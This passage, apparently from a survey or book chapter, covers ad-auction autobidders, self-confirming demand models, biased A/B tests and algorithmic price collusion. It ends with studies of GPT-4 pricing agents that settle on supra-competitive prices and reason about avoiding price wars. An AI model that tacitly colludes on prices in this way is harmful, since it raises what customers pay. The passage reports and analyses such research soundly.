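A second test in *PlatformBid* gives cleaner evidence that bids affect other bidders. Half of the 48 advertisers used the method under test, and the other half always used a Decision Transformer. The reported averages imply that the Decision Transformer advertisers scored about 316 when the others used GAS, but about 238, a quarter less, when the others used GAVE. Their own method stayed the same, so the drop came from how the other 24 advertisers bid.

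For a single agent, the closest evidence comes from Yang, Zuo and Kim. With the bids of the other 47 advertisers fixed, their method scored 33.88 and a Decision Transformer scored 30.81. In a separate experiment where the rivals bid live, under normal conditions, their method scored 33.51, about 1% lower, and the Decision Transformer scored 31.24, about 1% higher. Both changes are smaller than the usual variation between test periods. One advertiser among 48 may have had little effect on the market, though the two experiments were not designed to be compared.

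The experimenters then raised the rivals' budgets by 10%. Their method lost 7.2% of its score, a feedback controller lost 9.0% and the Decision Transformer lost 22.6%. None of the loss can be attributed to the agent's own bids, because the experimenters imposed the shift from outside.

To isolate the agent's own effect, a study would need to run the same new policy twice on the same traffic, once with rivals free to respond and once with rivals repeating the bids they had made against the agent's old policy. The difference in score would be the effect of the rivals' responses to the change. None of these studies made that comparison.

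Even the live rivals in these simulations follow policies trained in advance, although they react to their remaining budgets and recent results. None of these tests includes a rival that learns over several weeks to save money for the afternoon.

### Many autobidders together

In *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2026, first version 2025), Mou, Xu and colleagues criticise industrial methods for optimising each advertiser's bids as if all the others were fixed. They propose that the platform choose all the multipliers together so that they form a Nash equilibrium, where no advertiser could do better by changing its own bids alone. In their second-price model, this means that every advertiser either spends its whole budget or has reached the highest multiplier allowed. If several sets of multipliers qualify, the platform looks for the one with the highest total value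 to advertisers.

Their example with three advertisers and ten impressions has two equilibria. The multipliers are 0.664, 1.290 and 0.361 in the first, and 1.015, 0.856 and 0.262 in the second. All three advertisers spend their full budgets in both, but the total value is 5.2% higher in the second. An advertiser with data only from the first equilibrium would have no sign that the second existed.

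If the algorithm converges, the theory guarantees that it reaches a point satisfying the usual first-order conditions for an optimum. That optimum may be only local, so the algorithm may not find the best equilibrium. The analysis assumes that the algorithm solves each intermediate step exactly and that advertisers interfere with one another only to a limited extent. The method also requires a platform that controls every autobidder, so a single advertiser could not use it to predict how its rivals will react.

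Autobidders that adjust their bids independently may never settle. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study second-price auctions in which each autobidder maximises value while meeting a return-on-spend target, a minimum value per dollar. The autobidders have no budgets, and each is given the exact value of every item to its advertiser. Earlier work had shown that the bid multipliers in such a market can keep moving in a pattern that almost repeats. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that they can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting bids grow until the later bids are completely different.

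A system with only two autobidders and two items can become chaotic if the autobidders adjust in large enough discrete steps. One of these cases behaves like the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos. Under the rule x → 4x(1 − x), for instance, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.448 and 0.719 after eight steps.

Chaos can also occur without large steps, when autobidders adjust continuously. Anagnostides and colleagues designed a market whose multipliers approximate the behaviour of Chua's circuit, a chaotic electronic circuit, as closely as desired. They checked numerically that nearby trajectories separate. The construction needs carefully chosen items, values and reserve prices, so it shows that chaos is possible in such auctions but doesn't establish that real ad markets are chaotic.

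Nothing outside the auction changes in these models, so the bidders cause every price movement. Any one bidder could easily mistake these movements for outside shift. It also could not trace Friday's price back to its own bid on Monday, since a slightly different bid by anyone would have changed Friday's price. Still, the outcome need not be bad for advertisers as a group. Earlier studies of closely related dynamics proved that total value, measured in a way that allows for what advertisers can pay, is at least half the highest possible, even if the bids never settle.

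### Shown ads become training data

A search engine that charges by the click usually ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, so the highest bid doesn't always win. If two advertisers each bid $1 and the predicted chances are 3% and 2%, the first ad appears. The second ad's real chance might be 5%, but the search engine won't get the data to correct its prediction unless it shows the ad.

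*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an early account of this loop in the Bing search engine's ad system. The model's predictions help decide which ads appear, and clicks on those ads train the next model. The paper also describes two slower loops. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them, and advertisers adjust their bids based on their returns. Each page has very little effect, but the combined effects become measurable after a few weeks.

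One of their examples shows how a more accurate model could make the system perform worse. They considered using the predicted click rate of the top ad to help predict clicks on the ad below it. In a sample of Bing pages, the second ad's click rates were:

| | Top ad has a low predicted rate | Top ad has a high predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Second ad has a low predicted rate | 5.1% | 4.8% |
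| Second ad has a high predicted rate | 18.1% | 15.6% |

When all pages are counted together, a strong top ad seems to help the ad below it, but within each of the lower rows it seems to hurt that ad. This is probably because people who are looking for something to buy click more on every ad, so strong top ads tend to appear on pages where the second ad also does well.

The new model would therefore probably lower its predictions for second ads on commercial searches. Fewer of those ads would reach the minimum score for the main column, and more would move to the sidebar, where users are less likely to notice them. Bottou and colleagues expected this to lose clicks and money, even though the predictions would be better.

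They estimate what a different model would have earned by reweighting logged pages with importance ratios like those OPEN uses for policies. This method treats each page as a separate trial, so it estimates the result of a change "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They recommend also tracking signs of those reactions, such as human ratings of ad relevance and estimates of how much advertisers gain from the auctions.

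### Why A/B tests can mislead

An A/B test applies a new method to a random part of the traffic and the old method to the rest. The comparison is fair only if what happens in one arm doesn't affect the other, but in an auction market it often does.

In the budget-draining example, bidding $1.80 instead of $1.00 raised the agent's share of auctions from 10% to 50%. If the agent tests the two bids in alternate auctions, the rival pays $1.80 in one arm and $1.00 in the other, and runs out of money after winning 32 auctions in each. The agent then wins the remaining 18 in each arm. Both bids win 36% of their auctions, so the test shows no difference, because both arms benefit when the higher bid drains the rival's budget.

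Budget splitting avoids this by giving each arm its own share of every budget. With $45 in each arm, the rival wins 25 of the 50 auctions against a bid of $1.80 and 45 of the 50 against a bid of $1.00. The agent's shares are then 50% and 10%, which are the correct figures. But the agent cannot divide a rival's budget, so only the platform could run this test. (More general ways to find the cause of a change do not all need the platform's help.)

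Shared budgets can also create an apparent effect where there is none. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) gives the example of a buyer who already spends a full $100 budget, so an improved product cannot increase their spending. In an ordinary test, however, the improved arm might attract $60 and leave $40 for the other, an apparent gain of 50%. The paper calls this cannibalization bias. If the budget were split evenly between the arms, each would spend $50 and the false gain would disappear.

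Budget-split research cited in *The Price of Isolation* (2026) found that the bias can reach 230% of the effect size. Testing the new method on some campaigns and the old one on others has the same problem. It also has little statistical power, according to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), because budgets range from under $100 to over $1 million. The guide compares budget splitting to running two parallel marketplaces with identical budgets.

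The proof that budget splitting is unbiased assumes limited interference and a stable system, as *Near-Optimal Experimental Design Under the Budget Constraint in Online Platforms* (2023) notes. For this to hold in the example, the rival has to bid in each half of the market as it would in the whole. If its autobidder used one multiplier for both arms, prices in one arm would still affect its bids in the other.

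Companies also cannot run many such tests at a time. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) proposes running several at once in separate market segments and tries to correct for the interference that remains between segments.

Even with separate budgets, the two arms may share training data. Oh and colleagues studied two click models that learn from a common log. Each model then trains partly on ads that the other chose, in auctions that it might not have won itself. Separate logs remove this bias but leave each model with less data. As a compromise, they let each model train on the other's records only where the two would have made similar choices. In a simulation, keeping the 22% of records where both models chose the same ad brought the trained model closest to a reference model that had never shared data, at a distance of 0.51, compared with 0.80 for separate logs and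 6.61 for full sharing.

The live test is much less conclusive. It compared the models for one advertiser over three days. The cost per click in local currency was 19.58 with the reference model, 20.02 with one of the filtered models and 9.73 with the model trained on the full shared log. But it was also low, at 10.74, with the model that had its own separate log and therefore no bias from shared data. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the test cannot show whether the differences came from sharing data, having too little data or chance.

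## False demand models that the seller's own data confirm

A seller that sets its own prices sees how much it sells only at the prices it charges, much like a bidder that sees results only from the auctions it wins. It needs a demand model to estimate sales at other prices. That model can be wrong about every other price and still correctly forecast sales at the prices the seller charges.

A false belief is self-confirming if it agrees with all the data that the agent's own behaviour generates. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines the idea in game theory as a situation in which each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. For example, a seller convinced that any price rise would drive away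 all its customers never raises its price, so it never tests that belief. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such beliefs "superstitions" and argue that they also underlie Lucas's 1976 argument about changes in economic policy.

That seller could have believed the truth. A seller with a misspecified model, which leaves out something that affects the outcome, cannot. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the theory to this case. Their agent considers only a limited set of models. In equilibrium, it acts optimally given its beliefs, and it believes only in models from the set that best fit the data its actions produce. The misfit of model θ is

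K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) E[ln(Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x))]

where σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q gives the true probabilities of each outcome y, and Q_θ gives the model's. Actions that the agent never takes have no weight, so a model can be badly wrong about them at no cost to its fit. If the set of models includes the truth, the definition reduces to self-confirming equilibrium.

One of their examples is a seller that can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, which fits the line 42 − 4p. But the seller considers only lines a − bp with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. If it always charged 2, its best-fitting line would be 40 − 3p, which is right at 2 but predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, so the seller would be tempted to raise its price. In equilibrium it believes demand is 40 − 3.33p, under which both prices seem to earn 66.7,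 and it charges 10 once in every 36 periods. Each time it earns 20 instead of 68, and it never stops, even with endless data at both prices. Its belief is the best fit among the lines it considers, but it is not self-confirming, because its forecasts are slightly wrong at 2 and badly wrong at 10.

A performatively stable model, by contrast, need not involve any false belief. The shop's forecast of 20 was both stable and true. The shop would hold a self-confirming belief only if it concluded that it would sell 20 units no matter how much shelf space it gave the product.

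### Two sellers that ignore each other

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are

q = 10 − 2p + p′

where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. A seller that knows this earns most by charging (10 + p′)/4. Both sellers are doing so when both charge 3.33, which is therefore the Nash price, and each then earns 22.2. If they chose their prices together to maximise their joint profit, they would both charge 5, sell 5 units and earn 25.

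Now suppose neither seller's model includes the rival's price, and the two prices have always moved together. When both charged 4, each sold 6 units, and when both charged 4.50, each sold 5.5. The line 10 − p fits these records perfectly. It implies the best price is 5, so each seller charges 5 and sells 5 units, as it expected.

When its rival charges 5, however, a seller's true demand is 15 − 2p. It could charge 3.75, sell 7.5 units and earn 28.1. Its model predicts that it would sell only 6.25 units at that price and earn 23.4, so the seller sees no reason to try it.

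The same thing can happen when the prices move together only partly. Suppose that whenever a seller's price was one unit higher, its rival's was k units higher on average. The seller then estimates that it loses 2 − k sales for each unit it adds to its price, because the rival's increase sent some customers back. If demand is linear, revenue peaks where the price times this estimated loss equals sales. When both sellers charge p, each sells 10 − p, so prices settle where p(2 − k) = 10 − p, or p = 10/(3 − k).

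| Rival's price change per unit of own (k) | Estimated sales lost per unit of price | Price where both settle | Each seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Average sales match the forecast in every row, but only the sellers in the second row correctly estimate how customers respond to their price. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied such sellers in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* and found that their prices could end up above, at or below the Nash price, depending on where the sellers started.

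### Independent algorithms that run the same experiments

In the example, the two prices moved together by assumption. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) shows how prices set by algorithms can move together even when the algorithms neither communicate nor observe each other's prices.

Two simulated sellers each chose among 91 prices, from $0.10 to $1.00, using an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which works like RAW-UCB but always averages all of a price's past results. The Nash price was $0.40 and the joint-profit price was $0.80. The experimenters ran 500 simulations of 2 million periods at each of several signal-to-noise ratios, which compare the largest possible profit with the size of the random shocks to it.

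The median price ended at $0.47 when the shocks were up to ten times the largest profit, and at $0.75 when they were at most a tenth of it. The two sellers' typical prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest simulations and 69% of the least noisy.

Without much noise, the two algorithms get similar results and so run similar experiments at the same time. Each seller then tries a high price mostly when its rival does too, so the high price looks profitable. With heavy noise, they try different prices at different times, which lets each seller discover that undercutting its rival is profitable.

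Hansen and colleagues prove this for an extreme case with two prices and no noise. Each algorithm tries both prices in the first two periods. Even if one starts high and the other low, by the third period both have recorded one high price against a low rival and one low price against a high rival. They therefore choose the same price in the third period and every period after it. Each is then in effect comparing "both high" with "both low", and the share of low-price periods shrinks towards zero, even though a low price would earn either seller more, whatever the other charged.

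They also directly changed the correlation between the sellers' price experiments. When both sellers used an algorithm that picked a random price 1% of the time, the median price stayed at $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other copied its price, prices ended close to what a monopolist using the same algorithm would charge, even with heavy noise. These results are good evidence that correlated experiments raise the price, rather than low noise in itself.

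*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) extends the two-price result to other algorithms. Two copies of any deterministic bandit algorithm always end up charging the high price. Two algorithms that never stop randomising do not charge it in the long run, and two whose randomness fades sometimes do.

The evidence from real markets is thin. Hansen and colleagues compared the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 popular products on Amazon. They used a steady number of new reviews per day as a rough sign of steady demand. The two sellers' prices tended to move together more closely, and to be higher relative to other sellers' prices, for products where this number varied least. This fits the theory, but the researchers could not observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or sales.

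### Which way the bias goes

The abstract of *Algorithmic Collusion* attributes the high prices to sellers that "overestimate the own price sensitivity". Read literally, this is backwards, because a seller that overestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price would charge less.

The confusion arises because the effect of price on sales is negative. In the two-seller example, raising the price by one unit changes sales by −2, but the seller estimates −1. The estimate is the higher number, but it describes customers who care less about price. In their online appendix, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) say that the estimated sensitivity is "lower in absolute value" and derive the same result. Suppose a seller's demand falls by β for each unit increase in its own price and rises by γ for each unit increase in its rival's. If the two prices have moved in step, the seller estimates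 a fall of only β − γ.

The price moves because of the error in the slope. Cooper and colleagues, cited in the appendix, found that sellers reach the Nash price when they already know the effect of their own price and estimate only the overall level of demand, but reach the joint-profit price when they know the level and estimate the slope.

### Random prices that still lead to high ones

Independent random experiments at the start may not prevent this, as Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) show in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. In their model, each firm first charges independent random prices for a while. It then repeatedly fits a demand line to its entire price and sales history, leaving out rivals' prices, and charges the best price according to that line.

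Suppose the two sellers from the example each start with 100 random prices around 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Leaving chance aside, each correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 loses it 2 sales, and moves to 3.13, the best response to a rival at 2.50. Because both sellers raise their prices, each sells 6.88 units instead of the 6.25 it expected. Its model leaves out the rival, so it can fit the extra sales only by treating customers as less sensitive to price. It lowers its estimate of the lost sales from 2 to 1.72 and raises its price to 3.43, already above the Nash price. The next prices are 3.84 and 4.25, and they continue towards 5.

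The first forecast was wrong, so these sellers did get a warning. Refitting the line absorbed it.

If the sellers start around 4 instead, their first estimates lead them both to cut their prices to 3.50. But cutting together also makes customers look less price-sensitive, which raises the recommended price again. If the random variation is small, the price returns almost to 4, where the table gives k as 0.5. Baek and colleagues prove the general pattern for firms that explore around the same average price. As the random variation shrinks and the run gets longer, prices settle at that average if it lies between the Nash and joint-profit prices. Otherwise, they settle at the joint-profit price, or at the highest price allowed if that is lower.

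Firms that explore around different prices also end up above the Nash price if their average prices are all below their best responses to the others, or all above, so that they start by moving in the same direction. Sellers exploring around 2.50 and 2.80 meet this condition, because their best responses are 3.20 and 3.13. Sellers exploring around 2.50 and 4 do not, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Wider random variation brings prices closer to the Nash price, because it gives each firm more data in which only its own price changed.

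Baek and colleagues also simulated rental housing in central Boston, with 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households based on survey data. Each rental acted as a separate firm that explored for 50 periods and then set its rent by this method for 450. From most starting points, most rents ended above the Nash level, and the increase was largest when firms had explored well above or below that level. In a separate test of shorter runs, at least nine in ten rents were above the Nash level after five pricing periods.

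The simulation treats the observed Boston rents as the Nash level and sets each rental's costs to make this true. It therefore shows that the mechanism still operates when demand is realistic, but not that any landlord's actual rent is high because of it.

The result may also depend on firms being alike. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates two sellers whose experiments shrink over time. When both sellers' experiments shrank at the same rate, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one seller's shrank much more slowly than the other's, prices clustered around the Nash price and the near-collusive outcomes disappeared.

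### Airlines that sell too many cheap seats

The false model mostly raises both sellers' revenue in these pricing examples, but in airline ticketing a false model can steadily reduce revenue. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that reserves some seats for customers paying the high fare. The airline sets the number of reserved seats, called the protection level, from past sales of high-fare tickets.

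The model leaves out customers who would pay the high fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can. When the airline releases more cheap seats, these customers switch, and high-fare sales fall. The airline concludes that fewer people want high-fare tickets and reserves fewer seats at that fare on the next flight, so more customers switch.

An earlier version by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) includes an example with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers want only a cheap ticket, 50 more will take either but prefer the cheap one, and then 50 will buy only at the high fare. The best protection level is 95. The airline's initial model, which has no flexible customers, gives 70, a modest error.

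Updating from sales data makes the problem much worse. In ten simulated histories that all started with every seat reserved for high-fare customers, the protection level drifted down towards the worst possible value, which is to reserve nothing. Reserving nothing earns about 71 per flight, compared with about 97 at the best level. Few people buy high-fare tickets, as the airline forecasts, because the cheap seats last until the plane is nearly full.

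### Why accurate forecasts don't prove the model right

The sellers charging 5 might defend their model by pointing to its forecasts. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Sales have matched the model's forecasts at the prices the seller charged.
2. The seller has charged enough different prices to rule out luck.
3. If the seller now changes its price by choice, its sales will change as they did when its price changed in the past.
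4. Therefore the model correctly predicts that cutting the price to 3.75 would bring in 23.4, and the seller should stay at 5.

In the example, the first two premises are true, though the second would be false for a seller that had only ever charged one price. The third is false because the rival's price changed by the same amount each time the seller's did, and it would not change if the seller cut its price alone. The records describe what the seller observed at each price, but the decision depends on the effect of an intervention, which means setting the price by choice.

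Adding the rival's price to the model would not be enough to learn demand from the old data. If the two prices were always equal, a model where sales fall by 2 for each unit of the seller's price and rise by 1 for each unit of the rival's would fit exactly as well as one where sales fall by 1 for each unit of the seller's price and the rival's price has no effect.

The seller could separate them by deliberately varying its price. Suppose it tosses a coin each period to charge either 4.75 or 5.25, while its rival stays at 5. Its model predicts sales of 5.25 and 4.75, but it sells 5.5 and 4.5. Average sales are still 5, as the model predicts, so a seller that checked only the average would miss the error. The difference in sales between the two prices is twice what the model predicts, which gives the correct loss of 2 sales for each unit increase in price.

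This test lowers the seller's average revenue only from 25 to 24.875 per period. If random shocks to sales have a standard deviation of 1, the seller would need about 125 periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

The coin matters because a seller that changes its price on a schedule may be changing it at the same time as its competitors. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove that when sellers who cannot see one another's prices keep experimenting independently, their prices converge to the Nash price under certain conditions on demand. If their experiments are correlated, the bias remains however much data they collect. Light and Wang say experiments might coincide in practice because limits on how often software can update Amazon prices encourage sellers to make changes in batches, many sellers use the same repricing services,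 and some of those services reset prices at night.

The variation also has to continue. Wu and Zeevi find that sellers that ignore their rivals are sure to reach the Nash price only if their experiments don't shrink toward zero, so the experiments cost them money indefinitely. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their models can let their experiments shrink, and they earn more than sellers that ignore rivals.

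Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, argue that a single seller can do well with a linear demand model even when true demand is curved. The seller keeps testing prices on either side of its current one, so it gets the slope of demand right near the price it is charging.

A seller that discovers its true demand may not stay better off for long. It can cut its price to 3.75 and earn 28.1 as long as its rival stays at 5, but if the rival runs the same test, both will move towards 3.33, where each earns 22.2. If the rival instead copies every price change at once, the line 10 − p correctly predicts the seller's sales after a change, and 5 is its best price. The old records look the same whether or not the rival copies, but the coin-toss test would show a loss of 1 sale per unit of price increase if it does and 2 if it doesn't.

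## How rivals respond: evidence from algorithmic pricing

Even an agent that understands its customers perfectly has to predict what its rivals will do after it changes its price, and how soon.

Speed matters because a cut brings in extra money only until the rival responds. The two sellers in the earlier example each earn 25 when both charge 5, and 22.2 when both charge the Nash price of 3.33. A seller that cuts to 3.33 while its rival stays at 5 earns 27.8, so it gains 2.8 a period. If the rival then drops to 3.33 for good, the seller earns 2.8 a period less than it did before the cut. With a discount factor of δ and a rival that takes k periods to respond, the cut pays only if

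δᵏ < 1/2

The price cut is profitable for a seller whose δ is below 0.5 if the rival responds after one period, and for a seller whose δ is below about 0.91 if the rival takes seven periods.

A temporary response can deter a cut. Suppose δ is 0.95 and both sellers return to 5 after a spell at 3.33. The cut is still barely profitable if the low prices last one period, but if they last two, the seller loses nearly twice what it gained.

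### Q-learning sellers and a forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that learned to set prices by trial and error. Each used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of charging price a in state s. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so a seller could make its price depend on what its rival had just done. After each period, the seller updated one estimate:

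Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new state, α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over all the prices it could charge next. The sellers tried many random prices early on and fewer as time passed.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later reused this market for a different kind of seller. Seller i's share of potential customers is

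qᵢ = e^{(2 − pᵢ)/0.25} / (e^{(2 − p₁)/0.25} + e^{(2 − p₂)/0.25} + 1)

where the 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. Each unit costs a seller 1. The Nash price is then about 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92.

The Q-learning sellers usually ended up charging well above the Nash price. Their profits exceeded the Nash level by 70% to 90% of the gap between that level and the joint-profit maximum.

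Calvano and colleagues then tested how the trained sellers responded to a price cut. They forced one seller to lower its price for a single period, then let both algorithms set prices freely again. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and prices stayed low for a few periods before climbing back to near their earlier level. In most cases, the forced cut lost money overall for the seller that made it, including the effects of the price war that followed. The experimenters could run the same sellers with and without the forced cut, so there is no doubt that it caused the price war.

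The response fits a strategy of punishing price cuts, but the high prices may have another cause. A Q-learning seller updates its estimate only for the price it charged. It may have tried a low price mostly in the early periods, when its rival was also charging low prices at random, and recorded a poor result. If it stops experimenting, it never learns that the same price would be profitable against a rival charging more. Prices would then stay high because the sellers had not finished learning, much as they did when sellers' models left out their rivals.

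*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) gives strong evidence that pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without the threat of a price war. Some of the sellers in the study put no weight on future profits, so such a threat could not deter them. Their prices could still end up close to the joint-profit level when each seller learned only from the price it had charged, but became competitive when each seller also calculated what every other price would have earned in that period.

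Forcing one seller to cut its price is a better test than looking at the price level, because it shows how the rival responds. But trained sellers rarely face a sudden cut, so their responses may come from rough estimates made early in training. If so, incomplete learning could explain both the price war and the high prices before it.

At first, the reason for such a seller's response makes little difference to a competing agent, since the price cut provokes a price war either way. The reason matters later, because a seller that merely hasn't finished learning may stop responding this way after more experience.

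These sellers also typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to get through 500,000 periods. Fish and colleagues list this slow learning as a barrier to using such algorithms, and also note that competitors could easily exploit them.

### Petrol stations that both adopt software

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations have to report their price changes to a central database, so the researchers had a detailed record of each station's prices over time.

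In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both stations adopted the software, by 28% according to an earlier version of the study. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it. This delay is consistent with the algorithms gradually learning that rivals respond to price cuts, since software that simply raised prices would have had an immediate effect.

The researchers could not see which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as changing them more often, making smaller changes or responding to rivals faster. But when one station starts changing its price many times a day, the manager of a station across the road may start doing the same by hand to keep up. Both stations could then look like adopters although only one has the software, and this error would affect the comparison.

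Stations may also adopt pricing software when they expect margins to change for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from its brand's adoption elsewhere, since a decision at headquarters depends less on local conditions. The contrast between markets with one adopter and markets with two is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market. It is much weaker evidence of how this happens, because the data include prices but not the calculations that produced them. Retaliation, incomplete learning and simple price matching could each explain the higher margins.

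### Predicting who will follow

Prices can also rise without any threat of punishment, if one seller knows that another will follow it. Suppose one seller in the earlier example sets its price, p, once a week, and its rival's software immediately responds with the price that maximises the rival's profit, (10 + p)/4. The slower seller's demand is then 12.5 − 1.75p instead of 10 − 2p + p′, because the rival matches a quarter of any price change. The slower seller's best price is 3.57, and the rival charges 3.39. Both prices are above the Nash price of 3.33, and both sellers earn more, although the rival only maximises its own profit that week. Brown and MacKay (2021) develop this argument in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*.

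Musolff (2022), in *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion*, finds similar behaviour among online retailers. Many sellers use software that slightly undercuts the cheapest rival, which drives prices down at first. Some sellers regularly reset their prices to a high level, which can lead the undercutting software to raise its prices too.

Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $10. At two in the morning, one raises its price to $15. If the other's rule is to charge a cent less than its rival, it moves to $14.99, and the two start slowly undercutting each other again from there. The first seller loses some sales by going first, but few people are shopping at that hour. Its strategy works only because it correctly predicted that the other would follow.

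The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon did this on a far larger scale. According to Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*, the lawsuit describes a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, that picked out products for which it "predicts other online stores will follow Amazon's price increases". The FTC says Amazon raised the prices of those products, kept them high once other stores followed, and made more than a billion dollars this way.

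In the two-seller example, raising the price from 3.33 to 3.75 costs a seller 0.35 a period if its rival does nothing and earns it an extra 1.22 if the rival matches it. The increase pays on average if the rival matches it more than 22% of the time. A seller that could predict which rivals would match an increase could raise prices only against them and avoid nearly all the losses.

Amazon denies the allegation. It says Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the company dropped the tool years ago because it didn't work as intended. It also says the FTC has confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct.

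No court has yet decided who is right. Reports give different trial dates because the court has moved the trial more than once, from October 2026 to 9 February 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial rescheduled to February 2027*, 2025) and then to 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026) still gave the March date on 30 November 2026, but it may change again because Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to keep it (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

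### Language-model sellers

A language model can set prices without long training on the task, because it has already learned a good deal about business. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. It could write notes for its next turn, but could communicate with its rival only through prices.

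The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. One version stressed that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other said that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the Nash level with both versions, but much higher with the first, where total profits came close to the joint-profit maximum.

Fish and colleagues studied how the agents responded to each other by fitting a regression that predicts an agent's price from both sellers' prices in the previous period.

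| | First instructions | Second instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the agent's own last price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Effect of the rival's last price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

With the first instructions, a $1 price cut by a rival is therefore associated with a cut of about 10 cents by the agent in the next period. If the rival kept its price down, the agent's total cut would grow to 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or about 20 cents. With the second instructions, it would grow to only 3 cents. Fish and colleagues interpret the pattern as reward and punishment, with stronger responses under the instructions that led to higher prices.

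But responses of this size seem too weak to explain the prices. Suppose each seller knew that if it changed its price, its rival would eventually change its own by a fifth as much. The demand formula implies that neither would then gain by changing its price once both charged about 1.56, which is only a fifth of the way from the Nash price to the joint-profit price.

The gap has two possible explanations. The regression mostly reflects small price changes, so the agents might respond much more strongly to a large cut. Or the agents might expect a stronger response than they would get, and so never make the large cut that would correct this expectation, which would be close to a self-confirming belief. The regression also cannot fully distinguish a response from a coincidence, because two prices that drift down together for similar reasons would produce the same pattern.

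### Price wars in the agents' notes

The agents' notes are better evidence of what they expected. Fish and colleagues split the notes into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents given the first instructions.

A model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether sentences about avoiding a price war affected prices. They went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with one such sentence, and had the agent set its price again. They did this with three sentences, for both agents, in 12 periods of each of the 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

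The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. The increase was smaller for agents with the first instructions (0.020) than for agents with the second (0.058), perhaps because the first group was already trying to avoid price wars.

When Fish and colleagues replaced the old notes with sentences about undercutting the rival, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the notes clearly mattered, though erasing the old notes might itself have raised prices. These effects are small next to the 0.45 gap between the Nash and joint-profit prices. Fear of price wars is one cause of the high prices, but probably not the only one.

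The agents therefore took their rivals' responses into account, in that an expected price war changed the prices they set. The experiment did not measure whether they predicted those responses accurately.

People also differ in how well they predict such responses. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) in which human managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, while those with lower skills preferred to undercut and overestimated how much they would gain. In practice, the lower-skilled managers charged less, got into more price wars and earned lower profits.

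Fish and colleagues used a model from 2023 for their main runs. They found similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2, and when they added noise to demand, made demand for the two products unequal, or gave the two sellers different pricing agents.

### When the sellers differ

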